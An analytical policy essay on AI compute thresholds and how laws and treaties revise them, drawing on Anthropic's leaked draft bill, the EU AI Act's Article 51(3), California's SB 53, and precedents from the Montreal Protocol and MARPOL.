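Anthropic's leaked draft bill combines a compute threshold with evaluations. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports a compute threshold of 10^25 and a revenue test of $500 million. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically test a company and its frontier models. The company could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

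Evaluators who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the draft would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment. So if an assessment took two months and they found the risk in the first week, they could wait almost two months to report it.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A court could halt the model for 45 days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. In June, the Commerce Department had Anthropic's models withdrawn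 within days of their launch, which supports the second point. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

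## Who may change the number in a law or treaty

A treaty's main text can define how to count training compute and leave the limit to a faster procedure. States then negotiate the unit once and later renegotiate only the number. Some environmental treaties work this way, and their members have changed binding limits in less than a year. The EU's AI Act also has a fast procedure for changing its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the European Commission does not appear to have used it.

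### Separating the unit from the value

In practice the unit and the value are hard to separate, because whoever controls the counting rules can tighten a limit without changing the number. In the earlier example, including the compute used to generate private synthetic data could raise a run's count from 6ND to 26ND. If a treaty with a limit of 10^25 FLOP began to include that compute, a run previously counted as 2.3×10^24 FLOP would reach the limit. The Commission set its counting rules in 2025 through guidelines, which the European Parliament and the member states can't veto, although they can veto a new threshold.

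Erben and colleagues want a stable definition of training compute that regulators and companies can rely on, although they expect new training methods to keep blurring it. A treaty could require the limit to be converted whenever the counting rule changes, but no conversion would cover exactly the same runs as before. If the limit were raised to allow for synthetic data, a developer that used none could train a larger model than before.

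Under New START, a joint commission could revise procedures if this didn't affect either side's substantive rights or obligations, but changing the limit of 1,550 warheads would have required amending the treaty. Making the limit hard to change was reasonable for warheads, which changed little during the treaty's fifteen years.

### Ratification, tacit acceptance and adjustment

In an ordinary treaty amendment, the parties negotiate and adopt a new text, and each government then takes it through its own approval process. In the United States, this usually requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The amendment takes effect once enough states have ratified it, and it normally binds only the states that ratify it.

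The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, took effect fairly quickly, in January 2019, after governments adopted it in October 2016. The United States did not ratify it until 2022. A 2005 amendment to the convention on protecting nuclear material took almost eleven years to enter into force.

MARPOL, the shipping convention that contains the sulfur cap, avoids most of this delay through tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent:

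1. The IMO circulates a proposed change at least six months before its members consider it.
2. The parties adopt it by two-thirds of those present and voting.
3. They then have at least ten months to object. The change fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
4. Otherwise it takes effect six months later, except for states that have formally refused it.

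The minimum time from adoption to effect is therefore 16 months. The ban on carrying high-sulfur fuel took that long, from October 2018 to March 2020. But tacit acceptance saves time only after governments have agreed on an amendment. In October 2025, IMO members voted 57 to 49 to delay for a year their decision on charging ships for greenhouse gas emissions.

The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure, called adjustment, for tightening limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. Expert panels assess the science, technology and costs at least every four years. A party can then propose new limits six months before a meeting. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote that includes separate majorities of developing and developed countries. The new limits normally take effect six months after the formal notice and bind every party, including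 those that voted against them.

The parties used this procedure in 1990 to turn a planned 50 percent cut in the main CFCs (chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans) into a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for developed countries. The first change took about eight months to enter into force and the second about ten. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each state ratifies, which is why the Kigali Amendment took longer.

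The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar shortcut. Its members used it to add the Novichok nerve agents to the treaty's lists in November 2019, and the change took effect the following June. So governments sometimes accept fast changes to a security treaty, at least when the change bans something few openly want.

### The EU's power to change 10^25

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission changes the threshold by delegated act. The EU's founding treaties let the Commission adopt this kind of rule when a law gives it the power. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 173* reproduces the part of the AI Act that explains this delegation.

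The Commission consults experts from the member states and then adopts the new number. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Parliament can block the change with a majority of all its members, and the Council with a qualified majority. If neither blocks it, the new threshold becomes law.

Besides raising or lowering the number, the European Commission could add further thresholds, a possibility its question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* mentions. The document also says the purpose of an update is to keep singling out the most advanced models, which suggests a higher number.

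Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year. At each review, the enforcement authority would consider how many models the threshold covered, how much recent models had improved, and how much more efficient algorithms had become. It could also call an extra review after an unexpected development.

These three kinds of evidence can conflict, and Erben and colleagues give priority to keeping the number of models manageable. They warn that a lower threshold might need an added cutoff based on a model's build date, to exclude older systems. They also say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, which is a good reason to review the threshold often rather than fix it at 10^26 for long.

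If the Commission had adopted 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 and doubled it every six months, roughly in line with the growth of the largest runs, the threshold would be 8×10^26 FLOP in December 2026, or 80 times the actual one. It would no longer cover Grok 4, which was trained with an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP. A regulator who relied on the trend alone could raise the threshold too far if the trend slowed or the starting number was too high.

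Industry lobbyists asked for a higher threshold of 10^26, and France and Germany also wanted it raised. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

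In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), a law firm's summary of press coverage, the delay applied to the qualitative criteria. A delegated act on the compute threshold was still "tentatively scheduled for 2026". But Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had not committed to an update.

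The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an 18 November meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the act. The board reviewed technological developments, but Uuk mentions no proposal to change the threshold. The board expects to meet next in early March 2027. If the Commission adopted a new number in December 2026, it would normally take effect in March at the earliest.

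The EU changed other parts of the act faster through ordinary legislation, which is supposed to be the slower route. The Commission proposed a package of amendments on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) became a regulation less than eight months later, on 8 July 2026. Lawmakers had a deadline, because strict rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August. Article 51(3) sets no deadline for reviewing the compute threshold, so the Commission can keep postponing a decision it has the power to make.

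### California's yearly review

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. These reviews are meant to ensure that the definition of a frontier model continues to cover models at the frontier of AI development.

The department must consider scientific developments, federal and international standards, and comments from companies, academics and others. The law favors simple definitions that outsiders can verify and developers can apply before training. A compute threshold fits these criteria better than test scores do.

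However, the department can only advise, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the number. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would probably not become binding before January 2028, when the largest runs could be five times bigger. The California law does at least require a published assessment every year, which the European act does not.

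Executive Order 14110 required the US Commerce Department to update the order's technical conditions regularly. Because the rule was an executive order and not a statute, Commerce could change the number without Congress, but a new president could also revoke the whole order with a signature, as President Trump did in 2025.

### What treaty proposals would do

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for stopping training runs above a compute limit. It doesn't choose a number, though it notes that proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP as an initial limit. An expert panel would regularly revise the limit, and regulators would have the power to change it quickly. The paper gives Article 51(3) as an example of such a power.

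Al Ramiah and colleagues would use capability evaluations to guide the panel but not to trigger a pause, because a test for known dangers can miss an unknown one. A broad set of tests would measure how much compute a given level of performance requires. When a model reached that level with less compute than the previous best, the panel could adjust the limit.

Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and the most efficient earlier model at some level of performance used 8×10^24. If a new model reaches the same level with 2×10^24, the panel could divide the limit by four, to 2.5×10^24. Because evaluations are imprecise, Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin. A threefold margin would lower the limit further, to about 8×10^23. They don't specify which tests the panel should use.

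This is a sensible way to use evaluations, since an error in one test would do less damage than if that test alone decided whether a model was legal. But the panel can learn about an improvement only after someone has built a model with it. Developers and governments also have a reason to hide their most efficient methods, because revealing them would lower the limit. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that asks the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results. A treaty panel would need the same capacity, as well as access to countries that may not want to grant that access.

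Belfield expects the 10^26 FLOP threshold for extra scrutiny to rise, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. The same evidence could therefore raise Belfield's threshold and lower the limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would also have to fall to prevent the same capabilities from being developed.

A revision clause should state what the number is for. Otherwise, a panel of experts would have to settle that political question, and each government could appoint experts who already shared its view.

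### Bargaining and consent

Regular reviews also give governments more chances to ask for exceptions. The Montreal Protocol ended most use of the pesticide methyl bromide in developed countries in 2005, but parties could apply for exemptions when they had no practical alternative. For 2005, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. The bargaining slowed the phase-out, but use still fell a great deal over the following years.

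Exemptions would do more harm under a compute ceiling than under a limit on methyl bromide. A few extra tonnes of the gas do only a little more damage to the ozone layer, but a single exempt training run could produce the model that the treaty is meant to prevent.

The right to refuse a new value, as under MARPOL, causes a similar problem. If a panel lowered a ceiling from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP and one major power refused, its developers could train with ten times as much compute as their rivals, and other governments would then have a strong reason to refuse too. The Montreal Protocol's rule that adjustments bind everyone suits a compute ceiling better, but a government might not join a treaty that could later impose a limit it had never accepted. Even under the protocol, a party can withdraw with a year's notice.

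Courts may also object to changes made by a treaty's parties. In 2006 a US federal appeals court ruled that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on methyl bromide exemptions was a political commitment rather than law that American courts could enforce. It reasoned partly that treating the decision as law would have let an international body make US law. The decision was not one of the protocol's formal adjustments, but the ruling suggests that Congress would need to authorize changes to a compute limit in advance.

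Voting rules could make such a procedure easier to accept. The protocol's separate majorities protect both developed and developing countries, and a compute treaty could require the agreement of the states with the most AI chips. The treaty could also restrict the size of each change. If the panel reviewed the limit twice a year and could lower it by up to a factor of three each time, it could cut the limit ninefold in a year. Any larger change would need ratification.

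If the leading states have a veto, the treaty's rule for what happens when they disagree becomes important. If the number stays the same, better algorithms gradually weaken a limit meant to prevent a certain capability, and a state that benefits from this only has to block the vote. The treaty could instead schedule regular cuts that take effect unless the parties agree to stop them. A state that wants a looser limit would then have to win the vote.

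The sulfur cap had a schedule of this kind. Governments also planned to review whether enough low-sulfur fuel would be available, and that review could have delayed the 0.50 percent limit from 2020 to 2025. In 2016 they decided to keep the 2020 date.

### Whether reviews can keep up

The table shows how much the technology could change between a decision and the date it takes effect. It assumes the largest runs grow fivefold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of either three or ten a year.

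| Procedure | Time from decision to effect | Growth of the largest runs | Fall in compute needed, slower rate | Fall in compute needed, faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, no extension | 3 months | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | about 9 months | 3.3 times | 2.3 times | 5.6 times |
| MARPOL tacit acceptance, minimum | 16 months | 8.5 times | 4.3 times | 22 times |
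| Ratified amendment, as for Kigali | 26.5 months | 35 times | 11 times | 160 times |

These figures leave out the gap between reviews and the time before the decision, which in the EU has been much longer than the three months that follow it. If a panel meets every six months and each decision takes nine months to take effect, the evidence behind a limit is 15 months old by the time a new limit replaces it. By then, the compute needed for a capability would have fallen about fourfold at the slower rate and 18-fold at the faster one.

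Scheduled cuts would reduce this error, because the panel would only have to correct the forecast. If the treaty assumed a threefold yearly fall and the real rate was tenfold, the limit would be about 4.5 times too high after 15 months instead of 18 times. A fivefold safety margin would cover that. Under a procedure as slow as the Kigali Amendment's, the same wrong forecast would leave the limit 14 times too high before a correction could take effect, even if the parties agreed on it at once.
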